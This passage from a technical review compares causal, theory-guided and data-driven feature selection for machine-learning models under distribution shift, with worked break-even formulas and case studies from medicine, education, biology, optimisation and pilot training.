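The reweighting argument fails when the weights also depend on the label. If diabetes itself became more common, the risk within each group would rise, as it did for people with high tau protein when Alzheimer's disease became more common. A reversed laboratory scale would break the argument more severely. Small changes in risk are harmless if the predictions are only "yes" or "no". The risk for people with both conditions could fall from 60% to 51% without changing the best answer, but a doctor who relied on the predicted 60% would overestimate the danger.

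The weights must be positive, since training data provide no direct evidence about a group they don't include. The model must also come close to the best possible classifier. Nastl and Hardt note that boosted trees and similar methods often do so on tables with relatively few features. This is harder for deep networks trained on images, because they can rely on an easily extracted shortcut over a more predictive feature.

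### Checks on the result, and one exception

Nastl and Hardt might have sorted some features incorrectly, so they trained another 468,000 models for further analyses and robustness checks. They removed features one at a time from the causal set and added features one at a time to the arguably causal set. In all but one task, no reduced causal set beat the full set out-of-domain. They also drew 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks, leaving out the two intensive-care tasks with thousands of features. None of these subsets did significantly better than the full set, except in the same task.

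Random subsets are a fairly weak check. A set of 23 features has about 8 million subsets, and most of them leave out roughly half the features. A sample of 500 is therefore unlikely to include the subset that drops only one or two harmful features. The sample does show that the full set was not easy to beat by chance.

The exception was ASSISTments, an online learning tool, where the task is to predict whether a pupil answers the next question correctly on the first attempt. Every random subset that beat the full set lacked the feature that identifies which skill, such as rounding numbers, is being tested. This feature is clearly relevant, and Nastl and Hardt classify it as causal, since some skills are harder than others. But the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the test schools.

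They do not explain why the feature did harm. The model may have learned how difficult each skill was for pupils in the training schools, while pupils elsewhere may learn the same skills at a different age or in a different order. Whatever the reason, the case counts against both simple policies. Leaving a feature out improved accuracy in new schools, but nobody judging features by relevance would have chosen to drop this one, and finding it required data from another domain.

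### Limits of the comparison

The strictly causal sets are much narrower than what a specialist would choose for prediction. In the two intensive-care tasks, the five causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. A doctor estimating whether a patient will survive would also look at heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen levels, which appear only in the arguably causal set.

The arguably causal set represents prior knowledge more fairly, and the evidence against selection is weaker for this set. Its shift gap was indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 of the 16 tasks, so leaving out the remaining features rarely made models detectably more or less robust. The two sets were also nearly the same in seven tasks, where the arguably causal set contained more than four-fifths of all features. In the sepsis task, it left out only one of 40. Predicting college completion rates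 was a much stronger test, because 84 of the 118 features had no clear causal link to the outcome.

Concept-based selection is broader than even the arguably causal set, because it could also admit the anti-causal features and so accept up to 23 of the 25 features in the diabetes task. The closest comparison added anti-causal features to the causal sets, and its results support the wider choice.

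The contents of the data also limit the result, because most of the diabetes features already have a plausible link to diabetes and none resembles a hospital watermark on an X-ray. Success with "all available features" in such a table does not justify giving a model everything a computer can record. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that other data might favour causal methods, such as data for predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, or for predicting hospital deaths after a change in the record system.

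Later work adds some qualifications. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* questions whether the causal features were stable, and *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes failures under shift to confounding. *CAFE* (2026) reports a case in which adding to the available features hurt performance. It compares methods of automated feature engineering, which build new inputs by combining existing ones. The researchers trained models on census data and tested them in different states and a later year. In two of the three tests, a method driven by correlation did worse than the raw features alone. Their own method, guided by an approximate causal structure, kept 91.4–95.2% of its in-domain performance.

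The method in *CAFE* treats causal knowledge as a preference and does not exclude every feature without a causal link, so its results are compatible with using all the original features. The results are evidence against generating many more features and keeping those that correlate best with the label.

### Heart-disease risk at a second hospital

Results from medicine also support using broad feature sets. Doctors commonly estimate the risk of coronary heart disease with scores based on a few carefully chosen features. In *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution*, a doctoral thesis at New York University, Puli (2024) instead trained models on a broad range of information from electronic health records, with minimal selection by hand. The models predicted how long a patient would take to develop the disease, and they outperformed existing risk scores at both the hospital system that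 supplied the training data and a second one.

This is good evidence that a model with many lightly selected features can work at a new hospital, but not that the number of features was the reason. The new models were also flexible and learned from a large hospital's own records, whereas an existing score uses a formula that other researchers fitted to other patients. A fair test of feature choice would train the same type of model on the same patients twice, once with the traditional features and once with the broad set.

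Comparisons between Puli's own models come closer to such a test. He trained models on every combination of feature groups, then compared those with and without each group. He measured performance by concordance, roughly the proportion of patient pairs in which the model correctly predicts who will develop the disease first. Adding recorded medical conditions improved concordance by a median of 6 percentage points, while every other group added less than 1. Adding measurements made most models worse at the other hospital.

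Measurements are medically relevant, so a panel of doctors would probably have approved them. A possible explanation is that hospitals differ in which patients they measure and how often, but the comparison does not establish this. Performance at the original hospital also did not reliably show which features were best to use. The models that did best at the second hospital were nearly all among the best at the first, but others that did almost as well at the first did badly when Puli tested them at the second.

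## How much a relation must change before leaving a feature out helps

Adding measurements made most of Puli's models worse at a second hospital, yet Nastl and Hardt almost never found a set of features that beat the full set in a new domain. Both results make sense if most relations change a little and a few change a lot. A feature is still worth including if its relation to the target has weakened slightly, but it does harm if the relation has reversed. Somewhere in between, predictions are equally good with or without the feature.

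### The break-even point

A small model from *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* makes it possible to calculate that point. In its simplest form, the target is

$$y = ax + s\,b\,r + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is an approved feature, $r$ is an unapproved one and $\varepsilon$ is noise. All three are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $b$ is the strength of the relation between $r$ and the target in the training data, where $s = 1$. In deployment, $s$ is the share of that strength that remains, so it is 0 if the relation has disappeared and −1 if it has reversed.

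With plenty of training data, a full model learns to predict $ax + br$, and a restricted model that has only $x$ learns to predict $ax$. In deployment, the restricted model misses the whole term $sbr$, while the full model predicts $br$ where the true term is $sbr$. Their mean squared errors are

$$\text{restricted: } 1 + s^2b^2, \qquad \text{full: } 1 + (1-s)^2b^2.$$

The two are equal when $s = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Leaving the feature out therefore helps only if its relation to the target loses more than half its strength or reverses. The table gives the errors for $b = 1$.

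| Relation in deployment | $s$ | Restricted model | Full model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversed | −1 | 2 | 5 |

The paper simulated only the unchanged and reversed cases. As the formulas predict, the model with all features did better when the relation was unchanged, and the model with only the causal feature did better when it was reversed. The paper also notes that a model that uses spurious correlations may keep its advantage after a small shift. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) treats a reversal of such correlations as a condition under which a benchmark is a reliable test of causal methods.

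The break-even point does not depend on $b$, but the size of the gain or loss does. If $b = 3$, the restricted model has an error of 10 whether or not the relation changes, while the full model has an error of 1 if nothing changes and 37 if the relation reverses. Including the feature can raise the error by more than it can lower it, which is why the worst-case theorem favours leaving unstable features out. Someone who cares about average error needs to know how likely a reversal is. With $b = 1$, including the feature lowers the error by 1 if the relation stays the same and raises it by 3 if the relation reverses. If these are the only possibilities, including it gives a lower average error when the probability of a reversal is below one quarter.

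In practice, exclusion rules usually remove many features at once. Suppose a rule excludes four independent features, each with $b = 1$, and only one of their relations reverses. The full and restricted models both have an error of 5, because the harm from the reversed feature cancels the benefit of the three good ones. Excluding only the reversed feature would give an error of 2. A broad rule can thus be much worse than a precise one, even when it removes a harmful feature.

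Training data from several domains also weaken the case for exclusion, because the full model then learns the feature's average strength across those domains. Suppose $s$ varies between domains with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the new domain is another draw from the same population. After training on $D$ domains of equal size, the expected errors are

$$\text{restricted: } 1 + b^2(m^2 + v), \qquad \text{full: } 1 + b^2\left(v + \frac{v}{D}\right).$$

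Exclusion lowers the average error only if $v/D > m^2$. With one training domain, the standard deviation of $s$ must be larger than its mean, and with ten it must be more than three times the mean. In this simple model, exclusion therefore gives the average benefit that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues describe only if the feature is very inconsistent or there are very few training domains.

These results concern squared error, and yes-or-no predictions can have a different break-even point.

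### When approved and unapproved features are correlated

In most datasets, $x$ and $r$ are correlated, so removing $r$ does not remove its influence. If their correlation is $\rho$, the restricted model learns a weight of $a + \rho b$ for $x$ instead of $a$, because $x$ now partly stands in for the missing feature. As long as the correlation stays the same in deployment, the restricted model's error is

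$$1 + b^2(s^2 - 2s\rho^2 + \rho^2),$$

and the full model's error is the same as before. The break-even point is still exactly one half, but exclusion makes less difference in either direction. With $b = 1$, $\rho = 0.8$ and a complete reversal, the restricted model has an error of 3.92 and the full model has an error of 5. When the features were independent, the same reversal gave errors of 2 and 5. Most of the protection has gone because the approved feature brings the unstable relation back in.

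If the correlation between the features changes from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, the break-even point becomes

$$s = \frac{1-\rho^2}{2(1-\rho\rho')}.$$

If the correlation between the features falls from 0.8 to 0, the threshold is 0.18, so the unapproved feature must lose more than 82% of its strength before leaving it out helps. Even if both features affect the target as before ($s = 1$), the restricted model's error rises from 1.36 to 2.64, while the full model's error stays at 1. Leaving a feature out can therefore make an approved feature's relation to the target look unstable even though the approved feature's effect has not changed.

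### Causal features whose relations changed

*A Shift in Perspective* argues that the causal features in Nastl and Hardt's study were often unstable. It reproduces plots from their appendix that show the size of the concept shift for individual features. The plots cover income, public health insurance and voting, the three datasets where models with all features had the largest advantage over models with causal features. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal showed the largest shifts. In the income data, these included place of birth and race. In the insurance data, they included age, difficulty with memory or concentration, and difficulty seeing, all labelled causal, and personal income, labelled arguably causal. Many features outside both groups shifted little or not at all.

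*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* concludes either that some of the labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables influenced both these features and the target. If so, the study did not test the causal theory, because the theory's conditions did not hold. The paper also criticises Nastl and Hardt for choosing the causal sets without first checking whether relations were stable.

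This is a good defence of the theorem, but it is little help to anyone who must choose features in advance, without a plot of how each relation will change. Checking which relations are stable across several training domains may help, but then the choice no longer rests on prior knowledge alone. Using the test domain for this check would invalidate the test.

The plots also do not show that experts cannot identify stable features. Nastl and Hardt classified features by whether they influence the target, not by whether they influence it equally everywhere. Race and place of birth can affect income, but the size of the effect depends on employers, local industries and discrimination. An expert could correctly call both features causes and still expect their relations to income to differ between New England and the rest of the country.

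The causal argument predicts stability only for the complete set of causes, so a change in the relation between a target and one of its causes is also weaker evidence against the argument than it may seem. Differences in measurement can change a relation too. Suppose that half the variance in a recorded feature comes from random measurement error. A linear model will give that feature half the weight it would give the true value, and this weight will be too small in a hospital with better equipment, even if the biology is identical.

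The critics' explanation for the success of the full feature set is plausible but incomplete. Features must be informative as well as stable to explain the result, because a feature unrelated to the target in every domain has no concept shift but does not help prediction. Nastl and Hardt's removal tests provide some of the missing evidence, since a few features without a clear causal link improved predictions in new domains. But the critics examined only the three datasets with the largest gaps, so their plots cannot show how often labelled causes are less stable than other features.

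Relevance and stability can also conflict. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) consider a model that predicts how many people will find a product review helpful. Its developers don't want the prediction to depend on whether the review is positive. But enthusiasm may lead a reviewer to write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. A model whose predictions must stay the same when only the reviewer's sentiment changes cannot use this added length and detail, even if they are useful in every domain. There may be good reasons to impose this requirement, but it lowers accuracy without making the model more robust to the changes its users care about.

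### Features that stand in for a hidden confounder

*When Shift Happens* gives a theoretical account of how extra features can stand in for unrecorded variables, as Nastl and Hardt suggested. In this account, a hidden confounder $U$ influences both the recorded features $X$ and the target $Y$. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, describe the consequence with a formula that, for a confounder with separate categories, can be written as

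$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_u P(Y \mid X, U=u)\,P(U=u \mid X).$$

The first factor can be the same in every domain, but if the distribution of $U$ changes, the second factor usually changes too. The relation between the recorded features and the target then differs between domains, even though every underlying mechanism is the same.

In an invented example, one extra unit of a drug shortens recovery by a day in each of three hospitals. Hospitals with sicker patients give higher doses. Average doses at the three hospitals are 2, 4 and 6 units, and average recovery times are 11, 12 and 13 days. If doses vary little within each hospital, a model fitted to the pooled data without a measure of how ill the patients were will associate higher doses with longer recovery, the reverse of the relation within each hospital.

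*When Shift Happens* reproduces such a reversal in a simulation. A linear regression with only $X$ learned the wrong direction, as did three methods designed for new domains. Adding summary statistics of $X$ for each domain, such as its mean and spread, recovered the right direction. Adding a feature influenced by $U$ improved predictions further, even though this feature had no effect on the target. In the hospital example, the number of other medicines a patient takes might be such a feature, because it indicates how ill the patient is but may not affect recovery.

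The benefit depends on the stand-in keeping its relation to the confounder. Suppose that

$$y = x + u + \varepsilon, \qquad x = u + v, \qquad r = u + w,$$

where $u$ is hidden and $u$, $v$, $w$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1 in training. A model with only $x$ learns $1.5x$, and one with both features learns $x + (x+r)/3$. Now let the mean of $u$ rise to 2 in a new domain. The model with only $x$ has an error of 2.5, and the model with the stand-in has an error of about 1.8. But if the stand-in reverses, so that $r = -u + w$, its model's error rises to 6.2. The break-even point is close to the earlier one: the stand-in helps as long as it keeps at least 48% of its original response to $u$.

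The paper's general argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Write $E$ for the domain, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $\phi(X)$ for the features as the model represents them. The central theorem covers the case where a hidden confounder influences both $X$ and $Y$, and the features are either all causes or all effects of the target. It states that

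$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = I(\phi(X);Y \mid E) - I(\phi(X);Y \mid \hat{Y}).$$

The information that predictions carry about the target equals the information that the features carry about it within each domain, minus whatever the model fails to use. The paper concludes from this that a model should learn relations specific to each domain, not only those that all domains share.

The equation fails in some cases within the theorem's stated scope. Suppose everyone at one hospital is ill, nobody at another is, and the same hidden cause gives a feature a different value at each hospital. That feature predicts illness perfectly in the pooled data, so $I(Y;\hat{Y})$ can be 1 bit. Within each hospital, illness does not vary, so the right-hand side is zero. The proof relies on inequalities that the causal diagram alone does not guarantee. In many of the paper's experiments, the terms that should cancel were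 close to zero, so the equation may be a fair approximation for those datasets.

Some features are neither causes nor effects of the target but add information about it within a domain. Including them increases what the model can learn in each domain and reduces concept shift, but it also makes the features of cases with the same label differ more between domains, which a model may need to control.

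The researchers took their evidence from tasks in the TableShift benchmark and used the feature sets that Nastl and Hardt had defined. The table gives average out-of-domain accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boosted trees | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
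| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| V-REx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

The last three methods use information about training domains. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst domain, and V-REx penalises differences in loss between domains. The strictly causal set was the worst for every model, but the arguably causal set beat the full set for three of the five. Most of the differences between the arguably causal and full sets are around a percentage point or less. Each model's result is an average over five random settings, so these differences may partly reflect how well the settings suited each feature set. Adding the remaining features to the arguably causal set reduced Group DRO's accuracy from 83.76% to 78.40% even in-domain, so a change of domain cannot explain that drop.

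These results support the hidden-confounder account less strongly than the paper suggests. The large gains came from adding features that plausibly influence the target, so they could have arisen simply because the smaller feature sets left out some of its causes. The features with the weakest causal link to the target are the best candidates for pure stand-ins for a confounder, but they were added only in the last step, where the results were mixed. A simulation with a built-in hidden confounder gave clearer support, because error fell as the researchers added more stand-ins. However, they had designed the simulation so that the stand-ins' relation to the confounder held.

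The direct evidence for hidden confounders in the real data is weak too. The researchers asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest some, and it named plausible ones, such as state economic policies that affect both household income and food stamp receipt. They also measured several kinds of shift, but changes in the mechanisms could produce the same shifts. Their estimates of concept shift are about 2 in seven of the eight datasets, but this quantity cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so the estimates can't be accurate measures of its size.

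Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, use the same account to explain why boosted trees do well on tables of real data. They argue that boosting implicitly sorts cases into groups within which relations are stable, then predicts well inside each group. This could explain why boosted trees were most accurate with all features and lost nothing from including the unapproved ones. It also means that a feature can help sort cases even if its own relation to the target varies.

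*When Shift Happens* acknowledges that no finite set of recorded features can fully resolve the ambiguity that hidden confounders create. Veitch and colleagues point out that a confounder may alter the effect of a legitimate feature, so that the feature's relation to the target differs across domains. Without a good stand-in for that confounder, neither a narrow nor a broad set of features will give reliable predictions.

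### Features with stable distributions

Developers might try to avoid unstable relations by keeping only features that look similar in different groups. In *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this with data from wristbands that record heart rate, sweating, skin temperature and movement. They compared 46 healthy people with 25 people who had opioid use disorder, some recorded before their daily methadone dose and some after. Everyone did the same calm and stressful tasks.

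The researchers calculated 340 features from the recordings. They compared the three groups in pairs, separately for calm and stressful tasks, and kept the 257 features that showed no significant difference in any comparison. They trained a neural network on these features, using data from 32 of the healthy people. The table compares it with the same type of network trained on all 340 features. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on calm periods and on stressful ones. Guessing gives 50%.

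| Test group | 257 features | 340 features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other healthy people | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| Opioid use disorder, before methadone | 62.8% | 65.4% |
| Opioid use disorder, after methadone | 68.5% | 68.8% |

The selected features did slightly better on healthy people and slightly worse on both new groups. Selection therefore did not help where it was supposed to, even though the researchers had used data from the new groups to choose the features. The drop on the new groups averages only 1.5 percentage points and comes from a few dozen recording sessions, so it is weak evidence that selection did harm. Xiao and colleagues suggest that some of the discarded features varied between groups but still carried information about stress.

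A feature's distribution can change without affecting its usefulness, as with the gene variant for Alzheimer's disease. The break-even calculation depends on the feature's relation to stress, given the other features. Comparing the groups separately under calm and under stress gives some information about this relation, but only for one feature at a time. The tests were also an unreliable filter. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 17 significant differences among 340 features in each comparison, and four of the six comparisons found fewer than that, so many of the 83 discarded features may have been at least as stable as those that were kept.

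The movement data are harder to interpret. In the researchers' own, more elaborate model, removing them slightly improved accuracy on healthy people but greatly reduced it on both groups with opioid use disorder. The researchers suggest that people move in similar ways under stress even when their bodily responses differ. Another possibility is that movement identifies the task, since people gesture differently when giving a speech than when watching a calming video. All three groups followed the same protocol, so this cue would work in all of them. If so, the relation would have $s$ close to 1 in this experiment and could fall below one half in daily life. The ordinary network with all 340 features scored only 57% on recordings from nurses at work, but many other things also differed there, including the sources of stress and how it was reported.

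## Studies that compare the two ways of choosing features

Outside personality testing, few studies compare concept-based with data-driven feature selection, and most of those that do also change something else. A direct test would change only the method of choosing features and compare the resulting models in a new domain. Nastl and Hardt came close, but their baseline was the full set of features rather than a data-driven selection. Xiao and colleagues selected features by how similar they looked in different groups rather than by their connection with stress.

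### Detecting whether pupils experiment properly

A 2012 comparison by Sao Pedro, Baker and Gobert, *Improving Construct Validity Yields Better Models of Systematic Inquiry*, found a large advantage for choosing features by prior knowledge. The study involved 148 pupils who used a computer simulation to investigate melting and boiling. A pupil might ask whether the amount of a substance affects its melting point, then change the settings and run the simulation several times. The researchers wanted to detect two skills from logs of the pupils' actions: designing controlled experiments, which isolate the effect of each variable, and testing the hypothesis that the pupil had stated. Human coders read stretches of the logs, called clips, and recorded which of the two skills, if any, each clip showed.

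There were 78 candidate features, mostly counts and timings of actions. For the automatic version, the researchers removed features that correlated at 0.6 or more with another feature, which left 25, including 19 timings. The filter discarded the number of controlled trials, which is almost a direct measure of the first skill, but kept the number of times a pupil opened the table of results.

The theory-guided version began with 11 features that correlated with the labels at 0.2 or higher. An expert ranked them by how well research on scientific inquiry supported them. Starting with the least supported feature, the researchers removed one at a time, trained a new decision tree, and kept the change if the tree did better on 100 validation clips. The final tree for designing controlled experiments used eight features, and the one for testing hypotheses used five.

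The table shows how well the detectors agreed with the human coder on 439 held-out clips. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Recall is the share the detector found of all clips showing the skill.

| Skill | Selection | Features supplied | Kappa | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Designing controlled experiments | Correlation filter | 25 | 0.30 | 46% |
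| Designing controlled experiments | Theory-guided | 8 | 0.45 | 58% |
| Testing hypotheses | Correlation filter | 25 | 0.24 | 44% |
| Testing hypotheses | Theory-guided | 5 | 0.70 | 86% |

Both detectors of controlled experiments did badly on clips in which a pupil collecting data for the first time ran the simulation exactly twice. Without those clips, kappa rose to 0.75 for the theory-guided detector and 0.44 for the other. The theory-guided detectors were also better at judging pupils before they had finished collecting data. After two runs in a pupil's second round of data collection, kappa for detecting hypothesis testing was 0.75 with theory-guided features and 0.44 with filtered ones.

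These differences are large, but they do not isolate the effect of prior knowledge, because only the theory-guided method used the labels. It used them twice, first to make the shortlist and then to tune it on 100 extra clips. The filter did not use them, so it could drop a highly informative feature merely because it resembled another one. An automatic search with access to the same labels might have kept the same features as the theory-guided method. Sao Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try more sophisticated automatic methods and that they used only one type of decision tree. They ran no significance tests because each pupil contributed several clips, so the cases were not independent.

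The experiment shows that deleting a feature close to the construct's definition because it looks redundant can make a detector worse. It is much weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the training and test clips came from the same pupils using the same simulation. Label frequencies did change, since the skills happened to be about twice as common in the test clips as in the training clips, but nothing in the design made a misleading cue stop predicting the label.

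In a later study, *Towards Scalable Assessment of Performance-Based Skills*, Sao Pedro, Gobert and Betts tested the detector of controlled experiments in a new domain. The 101 pupils, from a different school, added and removed seaweed, shrimp and fish in a simulated ocean ecosystem. The populations affect one another, so isolating the effect of one change is harder than it is with melting and boiling.

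Kappa was 0.61 on 226 clips, which is a good result for a new subject and new pupils. However, it varied greatly with the number of times a pupil ran the simulation:

| Simulation runs | Clips | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2–3 | 40 | 0.76 |
| 4–5 | 39 | 0.44 |
| 6–10 | 38 | 0.07 |
| More than 10 | 65 | 0.20 |

These groups contain 182 clips, so the other 44 must have had fewer than two runs. Those 44 are easy to classify, because nobody can show the skill without running the simulation at least twice, so they probably raise the overall figure. In the ecosystem, the researchers tested only the theory-guided detector. Its features transferred fairly well to short investigations, but nobody knows whether the filtered features would have done worse.

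### The Rubber Ruler Test

Tanaka and colleagues designed a much sharper test, in which they changed something that they knew could not matter. The two optimisation algorithms that their models compare use only the order of values. The Rubber Ruler Test therefore stretches the values unevenly, as if someone had measured them with a rubber ruler. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on the original problems. The researchers used 100 variants of each of 24 functions for training and ten other variants of each for testing. They sampled 500 points from each problem, computed 59 features from them, and ran each algorithm 31 times to estimate how often it beats the other.
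2. Stretch the test problems. The researchers put the values of each problem on a scale from 0 to 1, then replaced each value $t$ with $\psi(t)$, where $\psi$ is a random curve that always rises.
3. Run the algorithms again on the stretched problems, to find out whether the correct predictions have changed.
4. Recompute the features, apply the trained model without changing it, and compare its accuracy on the original and stretched problems.

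The curve has the form

$$\psi(t) = \frac{\int_0^t e^{s(u)}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{s(u)}\,du},$$

where $s$ is a random smooth function. Because $e^{s(u)}$ is always positive, a higher value stays higher after stretching, but the gaps between values grow or shrink. In the third step, the two algorithms performed identically on all 240 stretched problems. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from the model's use of features that stretching alters.

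The $R^2$ of 0.23 for the model with all 59 features on stretched problems was higher than with four other random draws of the curves, which gave values between −0.04 and 0.13. Random forests and XGBoost, two methods based on decision trees, showed the same pattern, with the $R^2$ for the full set falling from 0.83 to 0.17.

The 23 features that stretching can alter depend partly on the order of the values, so keeping only the other 36 discards useful information along with misleading information. A better way to apply the same knowledge is to replace every value with its rank before computing the features, so that stretching cannot alter any of the 59. The researchers compared these rank-based features with the ordinary ones for three pairs of algorithms. The table gives the $R^2$ on original and stretched problems. A negative $R^2$ means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

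| What the algorithms use | Features | Original | Stretched |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Order only | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| | Rank-based | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| | Both | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Order, with sizes used to adjust settings | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| | Rank-based | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| | Both | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Sizes | Ordinary | 0.78 | −0.80 |
| | Rank-based | 0.63 | −0.95 |
| | Both | 0.78 | −0.80 |

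Imperfect prior knowledge could still help. The second pair of algorithms uses the size of the values to some extent, so discarding sizes removes a little relevant information, but rank-based features still did far better than ordinary ones on the stretched problems. For the third pair, the assumption that only order matters is wrong, and rank-based features gave no protection. The advantage of rank-based features for the first two pairs remained when the analysis allowed for chance in the choice of functions, unlike the smaller advantage of the 36 unaltered features.

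Supplying good features alongside bad ones barely helped. The combined set contained every rank-based feature, but its $R^2$ on stretched problems was only 0.25 for the first pair, because the model still relied on the features that predicted best in training. Removing the bad features fixed this, but so did adding a stretched copy of every training problem. With the added copies, the combined set reached an $R^2$ of 0.69 on new kinds of stretching, about the same as rank-based features alone, though its $R^2$ on the original problems fell from 0.85 to 0.76. People who know that a certain change is irrelevant can therefore teach this to a model through examples, without removing any features.

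Such exact knowledge is rare outside engineered systems, partly because it is hard to check. The researchers could see from an algorithm's rules that it compares values only by order, and confirm this by rerunning it. A doctor may have good reason to think a laboratory measurement matters, but cannot change its values and rerun the patient's illness to see which aspects of the measurement have an effect.

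The protection also covered only the change the researchers had in mind. When they left one of the 24 functions out of the training data and tested on it, every version had a negative $R^2$, with or without ranks and stretched copies. The practical benefit was modest even on the stretched problems. The researchers used the models to choose among six algorithms for each problem, and measured how often the choice beat the algorithm that was best overall in training, counting ties as half. On the stretched problems, the choice beat that algorithm 62% of the time with rank-based features and 60% with ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. On the original problems, ordinary features did better, with 70% against 65%.

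### Biological knowledge and a virus of pigs

In biology, people may know which part of a system matters without knowing how each detail affects the outcome. Pamornchainavakul, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Translating viral genetic data to PRRSV-2 cross-neutralization using machine learning*, used such knowledge to study a virus that causes a costly disease in pigs. They wanted to predict whether antibodies against one strain would neutralise another, which would help farmers and vets choose vaccines. Their data came from 219 combinations of nine virus strains with blood serum from 25 pigs. They computed 3,856 features for each combination, mostly differences between the proteins of the two strains.

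Antibodies bind mainly to ectodomains, the parts of a protein that stick out from the virus's surface, so one version of the models used only ectodomain features. The data-driven alternative was Boruta, an algorithm that makes shuffled copies of the features and keeps a real feature only if it is more useful than the shuffled ones. The researchers trained 11 types of model on four sets of features, each with and without Boruta, making 88 combinations.

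The researchers report that models with ectodomain features generally did better than models with features of whole proteins, whether or not Boruta had reduced the set further. Boruta was less reliable on data from other laboratories. They suggest this is because Boruta uses the labels, so it can pick features that happen to work only in the training data.

The two models recommended for a single, widely sequenced protein do not show this weakness very clearly. One is a nearest-neighbour model that used 36 ectodomain features selected by Boruta, and the other is a boosted-tree model that used all 171 available ectodomain features. The table gives their balanced accuracy on strong and weak neutralisation.

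| Test data | Combinations | 36 features, with Boruta | 171 features, without Boruta |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Researchers' own | 40 | 92% | 87% |
| External set A | 24 | 71% | 80% |
| External set B | 67 | 89% | 76% |
| External set C | 15 | 72% | 75% |

Both models average 77% on the external sets, though the results with Boruta vary more. The best result on the researchers' own data came from using biological knowledge and Boruta together. The two methods can complement each other, with people deciding which part of the protein to consider and an algorithm choosing features within it.

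The external figures are also likely to be optimistic. Pamornchainavakul and colleagues chose these two models partly because they exceeded 70% on all three external sets, so those sets are no longer an independent test. The external laboratories used different procedures and definitions of strong neutralisation. This makes the test demanding, but failures are hard to interpret because a model could do badly either because its features were poor or because the laboratory defined "strong" differently.

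Biological knowledge does not always give an advantage. In a 2019 study of liver toxicity, curated sets of genes did no better, which is consistent with the breast cancer comparison that Goh and colleagues cite. A list of genes linked to a disease may exclude much less information than knowledge of where antibodies can bind, which rules out large parts of a virus.

### Fifteen cadets and thousands of subsets

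Prior knowledge may help simply by reducing the number of combinations that an algorithm can try. For example, Gambiraža, Popović and colleagues (2026) studied only 15 military cadets in *Comparative analysis of machine-learning methods for prediction of pilot performance*. They predicted how accurately the cadets would control the pitch of a simulated aircraft during sudden gusts and thunder. The features came from laboratory tests and fell into four groups taken from earlier research: heart and breathing measurements at rest, reactions to sudden noise, recovery from stress, and scores on cognitive tasks.

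Every model received four features, which the researchers chose in one of three ways:

- Shared and balanced: linear regression selected one feature from each group, and all models used the same four.
- Separate and balanced: each model selected its own four features, again with one from each group.
- Unconstrained: each model selected any four of the 20 features that correlated most strongly with performance.

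For each of the 15 cadets, the researchers selected features and trained the models using only the other 14, then predicted that cadet's result. The table gives averages over 15 types of model, with the error in standard deviations of the cadets' performance. For roughly normal data, always predicting the average would give an error of about 0.8.

| Selection | Mean error | Mean correlation with actual performance |
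|---|---:|---:|
| Shared and balanced | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Separate and balanced | 1.17 | 0.13 |
| Unconstrained | 1.10 | 0.15 |

Gambiraža and colleagues conclude that stable, theory-guided selection generalises better than a flexible search. The theory cannot fully explain this advantage, though, because models that chose their own balanced feature sets did as badly as unconstrained ones. Much of the advantage may have come from using a simple linear method to choose the features for every model.

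All five linear models did better when the inputs had to include one feature from each of the four groups than when any four features were allowed. For ordinary linear regression, the error was 0.61 with this rule and 1.43 without it. But seven of the ten nonlinear models did worse with the rule. The researchers had ranked subsets by how well a model fitted the 14 training cadets, and a flexible model can fit so few people closely with almost any features. When they ranked the subsets that followed the rule by how accurate the predictions were for cadets outside the fitting data, the error of a neural network fell from 1.77 to 0.71.

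For the linear models, the obvious explanation is the size of the search. There are

$$\binom{20}{4} = 4{,}845$$

ways to choose four features from 20, and with 14 cadets some of them will fit well by chance. Requiring one feature from each group removes most of these combinations. It would remove many of them even if the groups were arbitrary, so the experiment does not show that the psychological theory behind the groups was correct. A comparison with randomly formed groups of the same sizes would help to answer that. All the cadets also came from one programme and flew the same simulator, so the study tests protection against chance correlations, not against shortcuts that fail in a new domain.

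### Features that detect AI-written text

A 2026 task at PAN, a series of shared tasks in text analysis, was to tell human solutions to problems from AI-generated ones. It involved a severe change of domain, since all the training solutions were about mathematics but 84% of the test solutions concerned other subjects, mainly business. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, Condrey (2026) sorted the features of one entry by what they encode and measured how often each appeared in the training and test data.

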